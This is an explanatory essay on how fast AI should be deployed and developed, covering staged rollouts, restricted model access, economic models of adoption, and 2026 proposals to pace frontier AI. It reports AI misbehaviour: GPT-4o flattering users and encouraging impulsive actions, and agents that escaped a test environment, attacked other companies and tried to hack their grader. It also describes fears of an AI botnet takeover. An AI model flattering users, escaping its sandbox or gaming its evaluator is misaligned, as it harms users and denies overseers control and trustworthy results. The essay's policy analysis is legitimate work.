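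The lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay prevented it or that GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth misusing. The Brown students' model somewhat supports the second explanation, because anyone could download it for more than two months before OpenAI's final release, and OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it agree with users too readily. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

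According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tested the update in three ways that could have revealed the problem:

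- Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to approve releases measured excessive agreement.
- A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

The trial with users had a comparison group, but it measured the wrong thing. OpenAI judged such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used to train the new version. A model that has learned to please people will tend to get good ratings from them. A larger trial would have given a more precise result, but it would have been just as misleading.

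The rollout's stages were also too short to be of much use, because each stage has to last longer than it takes to notice a fault. The whole rollout took about a day, and OpenAI needed roughly two more days to recognise the problem, so the update had reached everyone before the evidence was clear.

OpenAI said it would test for excessive agreement, add a trial phase for volunteers, and block a release over worrying behaviour even when test results were good. The last change gives experts' impressions more influence. This might have stopped the April update, but it could also delay good updates.

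Companies publish accounts like these after highly visible failures. They have less reason to describe a fault caught by the first group to receive a release, so we cannot estimate from the known cases how often staging works.

### Restricted access in 2026

Some AI companies now also limit who may use their most capable models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a few organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release. Less than three months later, the company released a version with new safeguards to the public as Fable 5. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* describes the public and restricted versions as identical apart from the limits on what Fable's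 users can do.

Anthropic has kept this division in later versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) says the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and is available to all users. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply and go through a verification programme.

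Limiting who has access is different from limiting how fast access grows. In an ordinary staged rollout, everyone eventually gets the same version. Under Anthropic's arrangement, most people may never get Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public the day it was announced. Restricting Mythos 5.2 therefore did little to slow the spread of the underlying model's other abilities, such as writing software.

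Limiting how many people get a model at first and vetting who gets it suit different dangers. Suppose 1 in 100,000 people would use a model to attack computer systems. A release to 100 million people would include 1,000 such attackers. If the company started with 1 million people, only 10 attackers would have access at first, but the other 990 would get it later. Vetting could keep most of them out permanently. A small first group is more useful than vetting against an unknown fault that harms honest users.

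Vetted organisations are also not representative of the public. A security company may use Mythos for months without learning how Fable affects a lonely teenager who talks to it every night.

This arrangement has no comparison group either, since nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had given everyone the unrestricted version. A lack of major attacks might mean that the restrictions worked, that few people wanted to misuse the model, or that attacks went unnoticed. The arrangement also depends on the public version's safeguards, because anyone who gets around them may gain abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for approved users.

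### When rollback fails

Anthropic can withdraw its models because customers use them through its systems. Gangwar notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026) that Anthropic has already had to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives. A developer can't withdraw a model once its *weights*, the learned values that make it work, are public. It can publish a corrected version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using it. Staging can then only delay the next release, as with GPT-2.

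Weights can also become public without the developer intending it. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, someone leaked them 12 days after the online version appeared.

Even if a company delays a model's release and nothing leaks, people who want to misuse it can use a similar model if a rival releases one. Matching older models also becomes cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate that training a model to GPT-2's level cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 by January 2026, falling by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. If the same rate applied to a model that cost $100 million to train, matching it would cost about $1 million after five years. A delay may still be worthwhile if people use the time to prepare, for instance by fixing software that the model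 could be used to attack.

Some effects of a release remain even after a complete rollback. OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o, but it could not restore a friendship that someone had ended on the new version's advice. Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty update did not reinstate the flights cancelled because of it.

The stopping rule also has to reflect how serious the harm is. A company can reasonably wait for 50 cases if each one is a crashed program, but not if a single case could be a working method for making a biological weapon, because people could keep and share the method after the company had withdrawn the model. The company has to find that kind of danger before it gives the model to even the first group.

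## Economic models of how fast to deploy a risky technology

Economists have built models of how long each stage of a rollout should last when a technology might affect the whole economy. Most of these models are based on one of two reasons for going slowly. A slower rollout may let people learn that a technology is harmful before they depend on it too much to give it up, or it may give them time to develop protection against harm they already expect.

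Both reasons could justify introducing a dangerous technology slowly even if fast information did not destabilise markets or social networks.

Some of these models' conclusions are theorems, which hold for any numbers that fit the model's assumptions. Others, such as how many years it is best to wait, depend on the numbers the modellers chose.

### Waiting for information

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors. Each can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will eventually cause a disaster. If it does, every sector that uses it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back.

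In their main example, the chance that a disaster will ever come starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster is therefore mild evidence of safety, and after 30 such years the chance has fallen to about 5%.

A sector should switch when its gain over the next year exceeds the expected loss from being trapped. Suppose the new technology's output grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's. After 30 years, it produces about 20% more than the old one. The chance that a disaster strikes in a given year and traps the sector is then about 0.13%. If the damage would be twice the sector's output, a trapped sector would lose about 136 times the old technology's yearly output, counting all future years. The expected loss is therefore about 18% of a year's output, slightly less than the gain, so the sector should switch. If the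 damage would be three times output, the expected loss is about 29% and the sector should wait.

The table applies this rule to the whole example, in which damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology grows 0.6 points faster | The same, if it grows 1.8 points faster |
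|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption starts slowly and speeds up later. After the first couple of decades, adoption is slower for the technology that improves faster. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The other is that a year's delay loses a smaller share of total future output when growth is fast. The model discounts future output by 4% a year. If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, its total future output is worth 500 times this year's output. At 2.6% growth, the total is worth about 71 times this year's output, so missing one year loses a larger share of it.

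Acemoglu and Lensman prove that faster growth eventually means slower adoption, as long as the damage in each sector would be at least as large as what the new technology produces there. If the damage would be smaller, the result reverses and faster growth means faster adoption. The 40 to 60 years that full adoption takes in their example depend on the numbers they assumed. For the 20% risk of disaster, they took the median of about 10% that AI experts gave for existential risk in a survey and doubled it to include lesser disasters. They also assumed that half of the sectors would be unable to switch back.

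Private firms switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In the example with slower growth, a sector facing damage of four times its output should switch in about year 40. If its firms expect to bear only half that damage, they switch in about year 29.

A tax on using the technology can correct this if the government sets it separately for each sector. A single tax for all sectors can delay adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt. This limitation matters if the most harmful uses are also profitable, as AI-generated disinformation might be for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a government that knows which sectors are most dangerous can always improve on doing nothing by barring those sectors from using the technology until a later date.

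### Learning from use

In their model, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. They argue that this is not unreasonable, since people can often recognise possible misuse before a technology is widespread. Joshua Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that harm comes to light only through use, so slower adoption also means slower learning.

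Gans uses a model with two periods. The chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses the technology, so people learn nothing if nobody uses it.

Suppose a technology brings benefits of $1 billion per period, but has a 27% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does $4 billion of damage per period. Money in the second period counts for 90% as much as in the first. Using the technology everywhere in the first period produces an expected loss of $80 million. But there is a 73% chance that it turns out to be harmless and people can go on using it with confidence, and that prospect is worth $657 million. If people can give up the technology when it proves harmful, they should therefore adopt it everywhere immediately. With these numbers, this is the best choice as long as the chance of harm is below about 39%. Without any learning, the limit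 would be 25%.

If people can't give it up, the best choice is a partial launch. At a 27% chance of harm, about 45% of the economy should use the technology in the first period. At a 20% chance, about 69% should. (The formulas printed in the January 2024 manuscript do not quite match its payoffs, so these figures come from the payoffs.)

The next table shows how the chance to learn changes the best amount of early adoption, compared with a world where learning is impossible. Harm counts as "likely" here if the expected damage exceeds the benefits.

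| Can people go back? | People learn from use | People learn from waiting or laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | More early adoption | No change |
| No, and harm is unlikely | Less | Less |
| No, and harm is likely | More, unless harm is very likely | No change |

The two models differ mainly in how they assume people discover harm. With AI, this probably depends on the type of harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use. But before a company gives outsiders access to an AI model, it can test whether the model gives usable instructions for making a weapon.

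For many ordinary faults, the assumption that discovery is proportional to use also favours fast adoption too much. In the earlier staged-rollout example, a trial with 1% of users revealed the fault within a day, but in Gans's model that trial would have only a 1% chance of revealing it. The assumption fits better for problems that appear only at scale, such as traffic jams caused by a popular navigation app.

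Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommended small experiments instead of a pause in AI development, so that people could find harms while they could still limit them. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a regulator who first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a restricted setting, and then uses any test results to approve or withdraw it. They find that this two-stage policy achieves the best result for society. A tax equal to the expected harm falls short of this because developers and regulators disagree about the risk and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect.

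### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date. Information can come from greater scale, from time passing, or from the two together, as when a side effect shows up only after many people have used a product for years. The company may know more than the regulator. It is also more eager to scale up than is good for society, because it bears too little of the harm if the technology is bad or gains disproportionately if it is good.

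An *adaptive speed limit* caps how far the technology may scale up by each date, and the regulator adjusts the cap as it learns. For example, a regulator might let a company serve up to 10% of a market in the first year, then raise the cap to 30% in the second year if no harm has appeared and keep it at 10% otherwise. The company faces no charge for scaling up within the cap and an infinite penalty for exceeding it. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in control, given what it knows now.

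Their first theorem is that this cap gives society the best possible guarantee, whatever the company knows and however overeager it is. The regulator can't guarantee more than it could achieve by running the technology itself, because the company might know nothing extra. The cap guarantees at least that much. If the company goes as fast as the cap allows, it does what the regulator would have chosen. If even an overeager company goes more slowly, it probably has bad news that the regulator lacks, and the delay is good for society too.

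A tax lacks this guarantee because its effect depends on what the company expects to earn. A tax of $1 billion would stop a company from expanding if it expected to make $500 million, but not if it expected to make $5 billion.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its rule. The regulator might later switch if it sees an alternative that would do at least as well with every possible company and better with some. A company that foresees this could change its behaviour now to influence the later rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives the best worst-case guarantee and never leaves the regulator with such an alternative. The proof requires the technology to have finitely many possible levels.

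Neither theorem determines how low the cap should be. If the danger is remote enough, the regulator's own best choice may be to scale up the technology immediately, and the cap would allow that. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, and that AI may still be some distance from needing any such policy. The rule with the best worst case may also do worse on average than a rule designed for the companies that actually exist.

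The theorems assume that nobody can scale the technology back down, which makes early caution valuable. This assumption is realistic for a model whose weights are public, but less so for a chatbot that a company can withdraw within a day, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. If a company can withdraw a system easily and completely, it can learn from wide use with less risk, and the best cap would probably be looser.

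The infinite penalty is even less realistic. Suppose a company would gain $1 billion by exceeding its cap and has a 20% chance of being caught and fined $2 billion. The expected fine is only $400 million, so the company will exceed the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say who should set the limits or how to monitor and enforce them. Their model also has only one company. With several, a regulator would have to decide whether to cap each company or the industry as a whole, and companies outside its jurisdiction could ignore either cap.

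### When companies choose to wait

Companies sometimes have their own reasons to delay. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a small pilot, or wait for a better system. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm.

Suppose a system would earn $10 million this year and costs $12 million to install. Next year's best system will earn either $12 million or $24 million, with equal probability. A firm that has already installed this year's system gets only a quarter of the improvement, because its software is built around that system. A pilot costs $2 million and makes whatever the firm installs next year 20% more valuable. The table shows the expected profit over the two years, first with these numbers and then with faster progress.

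| Choice | Next year's best system earns $12m or $24m | It earns $22m or $34m |
|---|---|---|
| Install now | $10.0m | $12.5m |
| Pilot now, then decide | $7.6m | $19.6m |
| Wait, then decide | $6.0m | $16.0m |

The firm should install the system now if progress is slower, but run a pilot and commit later if progress is faster, even though faster progress makes AI worth more to it. Tewari proves that faster progress favours waiting whenever an installed system captures little enough of the later improvement and the firm is likely enough to want the later system. The effect weakens or reverses if firms can easily replace one model with another.

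The model doesn't include harm to people outside the firm, so it doesn't show that companies will wait long enough to protect them. It does suggest that rapid progress in AI need not lead to equally rapid full deployment. A firm that runs a pilot to learn which tasks suit AI may also discover some harms, but only those that show up within the firm.

### Two kinds of hazard

The models so far mostly concern the pace of deployment. The main argument for slower development is that people need time to work on safety, but whether extra time helps depends partly on what causes the danger.

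A *hazard* is the chance of a catastrophe in a short period, given that none has happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between two kinds. *State hazard* accumulates with each month that a model of a given capability operates. *Step hazard* accumulates with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows how a stronger model will behave. On a mountaineering expedition, state hazard is like the danger of each day spent at high altitude, and step hazard is like the danger of climbing each stretch of rock.

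Suppose developing a very powerful AI system involves a state hazard of 0.5% a month and a step hazard that totals 0.3 over the whole increase in capability. At full speed, development takes 18 months. The hazards add up, and a total of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−*H*).

| Development | State hazard | Step hazard | Total | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 32% |
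| 30 months, and nobody learns anything | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 36% |
| 30 months, and safety work halves all hazard | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 20% |

Slower development by itself makes things worse here. The developers still have to make every gain in capability, and they face the monthly danger for an extra year. The delay helps only if safety work cuts the total hazard by more than about 13%. The last row is optimistic because it includes the protection from the first day, when in practice safety work would come too late to reduce the hazard of the earliest months.

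Li Gan proves a more general version of the second row. If safety research achieves very little or nothing and operating the models carries some danger, limiting the share of computing power used to make models more capable always raises the total risk.

A complete pause can have a different effect because a company's computing power keeps growing while it waits, so it can later pass through the most dangerous levels of capability more quickly. In Li Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything. But this assumes that a given gain in capability is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. If it is more dangerous, the pause could raise the risk.

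### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

Li Gan uses these two hazards to test proposals for pacing AI development. Some of them are meant to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling without delaying development so much that a rival overtakes. Gan asks when a regulator can do both.

In the model, a company divides its growing computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard of all later models. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the regulator has to choose a rule without knowing.

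In the main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and no stage may be more than 12 months late, so it must finish within 30 months. Before any safety work, the final model's state hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it almost six times. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes and gets all the computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months and the work takes at least 17.2 months. If research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, the work would take more than 30 months, and no rule could meet both the hazard ceiling and the delay limit.

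The company can keep them by spending the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then following the original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the company can repeat its original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. This policy succeeds if research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes.

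At that minimum, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. They lose all of it over the first two years, because they get no service until development ends in month 30. If research is as productive as assumed, a version with 7.5 months of initial safety work also leaves a risk of about 8%, but customers lose only 4.1% of the five-year value.

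It is a theorem that a regulator can't guarantee both promises unless safety research reaches some minimum productivity, but the 75%, 8% and 13% figures are not proven. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supplied the 75% and the 18 months as judgments, along with the estimate that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk to 40%. To derive the productivity of safety research from the 40% estimate, Li Gan had to assume that such a regime works like a 12-month pause at the start. The split of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research is illustrative.

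Other forecasts put the risk of catastrophe much lower. Li Gan cites a forecasting group that put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk doesn't change the 57% and 69% thresholds, because the model lowers the ceiling in proportion. But the policy would then prevent much less harm at a similar cost to customers.

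The best time to pause for safety research depends on how well the results carry over to stronger models. If early results stay useful, it is best to pause at the start, and in the scenario a 12-month pause then cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If half of the knowledge becomes obsolete by the end, and stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive, it is best to start the pause at about month 9. Waiting too long is dangerous in either case, because three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months.

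The model leaves out several things that could change these results. It assumes that the company obeys the rule and that assessors can measure the hazard. It represents a rival with a fixed 12-month limit, although a real rival might speed up or slow down in response. It also assumes that the danger ends when development does, which may be too optimistic if the final system is itself hard to control.

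### Jobs and spending

Society may also need time to adjust to a technology that works as intended. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models what might happen if AI replaces office workers faster than new kinds of work appear. In the model, firms replace workers to save money, which reduces total wages. People then spend less, so firms earn less and replace more workers to cut costs.

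In the model, workers spend 85 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 15 cents, so spending falls by $70 if $100 moves from wages to profits. Chen acknowledges that other research puts the owners' figure at 30 to 40 cents. At 35 cents, spending would fall by only $50.

Chen describes three possible outcomes: new work appears at least as fast as AI replaces the old, wages fall to a lower but stable share of income, or the cycle feeds itself until wages collapse. Wages collapse if AI capability grows faster than a threshold, which is higher when new work is created faster. As with rumours and corrections, the outcome depends on the relative speed of two processes.

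Chen presents the threshold as a proved result, but the paper is inconsistent about it. With the paper's main numbers, the formula gives a threshold of about 45% growth a year, yet Chen illustrates a collapse with growth of 40%. The formula in the proof also implies that wages are more stable when AI replaces workers more readily, but Chen concludes the opposite in the text. The threshold is therefore not reliable enough to guide policy, though the general idea of a race between the loss of existing work and the creation of new work doesn't depend on this proof.

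The simulations also depend on chosen numbers. If AI capability grows by 20% a year and the government does not respond, consumption falls by 5% to 12% over ten years. When Chen varied all the numbers together across 2,000 simulations, the typical result was harmless, but about 14% of the runs produced a severe crisis. That share depends on the range of numbers Chen allowed, so it is not the probability of a crisis in the real world. Chen calls the exercise a stress test, not a forecast.

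In these simulations, wages start at 56% of national income. They stay above 40% if the government begins large payments to workers within six months, and fall towards zero if it does nothing. Slower adoption would give a government more time to arrange such payments, but the government could also prepare them in advance without slowing adoption.

Real wages provide little support for the model so far. Between 2019 and 2023, American wages grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, but this had also been true from 2015 to 2019. The difference widened after 2019, but with only 22 groups of occupations, Chen could not rule out chance.

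## Proposals to pace AI and the objections to them

In 2026, leaders of the companies building the most capable AI models began asking for ways to slow AI development. Their main argument is that AI may improve faster than people can learn to control it, not that faster information is harmful.

### The July statement

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

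A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that once AI automates AI research, its capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

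The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for pacing AI, so that society would have "the option to buy time". They did not ask for an immediate pause or name a speed or date. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

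### Four options for a government

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objected that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. The AI Futures Project had made a first attempt to define it a week after the July statement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, gave the US government four options:

1. Temporarily stop companies from improving their best models, for example by making them spend all their computing power on serving customers.
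2. Make companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research, and publish nearly everything the safety research produces.
3. Let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do AI research.
4. Set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have outside assessors enforce it.

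All four options slow development to reduce existential risk. The example numbers in the second option would leave at most 5% of computing power for making models more capable. The publication rule discourages companies from disguising such work as safety research, because publishing it would give the results to their rivals.

Lifland and colleagues thought the fourth option would be best if assessors could do it well. But a risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year, and assessors would have to rely heavily on judgement. Westover (2026) later argued against a similar rule on the same group's blog, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Under that rule, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to show this for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors under pressure might approve dangerous models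 anyway.

In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a simpler rule that would cap the share of computing power companies use for making models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year.

### A waiting period for new models

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the incident that OpenAI revealed in July, in which agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. This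 fear comes closest to a worry about propagation speed, because a botnet can spread from one machine to the next, but he proposes slowing AI development rather than the traffic between machines.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies, and would limit the pace of AI progress and the use of AI to improve AI. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

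Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model.

| Wait after each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians with wide margins of error. Those for the longer wait also make the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Research would continue during each wait, but with older models. Anthropic also delayed one large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

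The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) supposes that Claude will reach a critical level of capability after six more generations. The six waits would then total at most 84 days.

### Limits on how capable AI becomes

Also on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* would require companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Their reason, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. This worry is about AI's level of capability, so it would apply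 even if AI took a century to reach that level.

Altman and Brockman suggested *perplexity* as a measure, following a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first stage of its training, and better models have lower perplexity. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

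Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable because it leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan added that companies could game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

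Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much AI progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as capability at the frontier. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a limit could slow progress by at most about half. The effect would probably be smaller, because companies would work harder on improvements the limit didn't cover.

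### Bills in Congress

In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the AI policy publication Transformer described three American bills, none of which was law as of 4 December. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would slow development directly. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and in Li Gan's main scenario, all of the remaining development takes only that long at full speed. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would slow deployment but not necessarily development.

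None of these proposals would delay the individual actions of AI agents, although the evidence from markets is most relevant to that measure.

### What a delay would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 30 million more deaths. The delay would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to save as many of the 8 billion people alive today, on average. Whether the delay would be worthwhile depends mostly on how much a year of safety work would achieve, which nobody has measured.

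Slower development doesn't have to mean less AI for customers, though. Larsen and Dean illustrate their plan with a company that uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Under the plan, those shares become 19% and 51%. Existing models could therefore spread faster while the next ones arrive later. This would reduce the downsides of pacing, but it could worsen any harm from wide use of today's models.

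### Rivals who do not slow down

A company may want everyone to slow down but still prefer to continue itself, because continuing puts it ahead if the others stop and keeps it from falling behind if they don't. An agreement therefore needs a way to check that everyone complies. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even to enforce a waiting period, auditors have to know how companies use their computers, since a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored ones. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

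Other countries may also refuse to slow down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can delay somewhat and keep its lead because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. If American companies used 15% of theirs to make models more capable and Chinese companies used 64%, the Americans would still be using about twice as much for this work (15% of 9 is 1.35, and 64% of 1 is 0.64). This lead would matter less if China pooled its computers while American companies competed, or if American controls on chip exports failed.

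Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy or steal. This argument supports a short delay better than a long one. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

Such an agreement would be difficult. China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. The American think tank IFP recommends using the two governments' existing talks to prepare ways of verifying limits, in case both sides later want them.

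### Problems that only use reveals

If people discover harms mainly by using AI, as Gans assumes, holding it back also delays that discovery. This is a good argument against keeping finished models from the public for long, but a weaker one against slower development. Suppose a harm takes six months of use to appear. A company that releases a new model every four months will already have the next one in use by the time anyone notices, while a company that releases one every eight months will have two months to fix the problem before the next release.

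Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to reveal much about how powerful AI might go wrong. Today's models are far more informative, so extra time would be more useful now. But experience with current models cannot reveal a fault that exists only in the next ones.

### Who gets the most capable models

Rules that delay release but allow development would leave the most capable AI in the hands of a few companies. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman warned in September against concentrating AI power among a few entities. Anthropic already reserves Mythos for organisations it has vetted.

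Limits on companies' own use of their models reduce this problem. Under Amodei's waiting period, customers could use a new model while the company's researchers still had to use an older one to improve AI. However, any limit on development might also protect today's leading companies from competitors trying to catch up, and those leaders are helping to write the proposals. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* acknowledges that no one company should decide the pace.

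### Temporary rules that last

Governments may keep a rule after the danger has passed. China suspended its stock market circuit breaker within days because everyone could see it failing, but nobody would see the medicines that an overly strict AI rule had prevented. An expiry date would force lawmakers to decide whether to renew the rule, and a limit like Koh and Sanguanmoo's would change as evidence arrived. OpenAI's limits could also loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a limit that is easy to loosen may not restrain anyone. Downes (2026) thinks OpenAI's proposal amounts to having no limits (*People must remain in control of the future*).

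A weak rule can also last too long. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill could prevent stronger regulation later. In his November essay, Amodei says that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

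### Responding faster instead

Some researchers would rather prepare society for AI than slow AI down. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in how people and organisations work than on the capabilities of new models. They want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right, there is more time to prepare than the release dates of new models suggest.

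In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly want governments to avoid overregulating in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate competently if it becomes necessary.

A faster response can limit harm as much as a slower spread, as with a rumour and its correction. Suppose criminals use a new AI model to break into companies through a software flaw. They start with 10 companies, the number doubles every five days, and engineers take 30 days to repair the flaw. The table shows what happens if the model spreads half as fast, or if engineers repair the flaw twice as fast.

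| | Doubling time | Time to repair | Companies affected |
|---|---|---|---|
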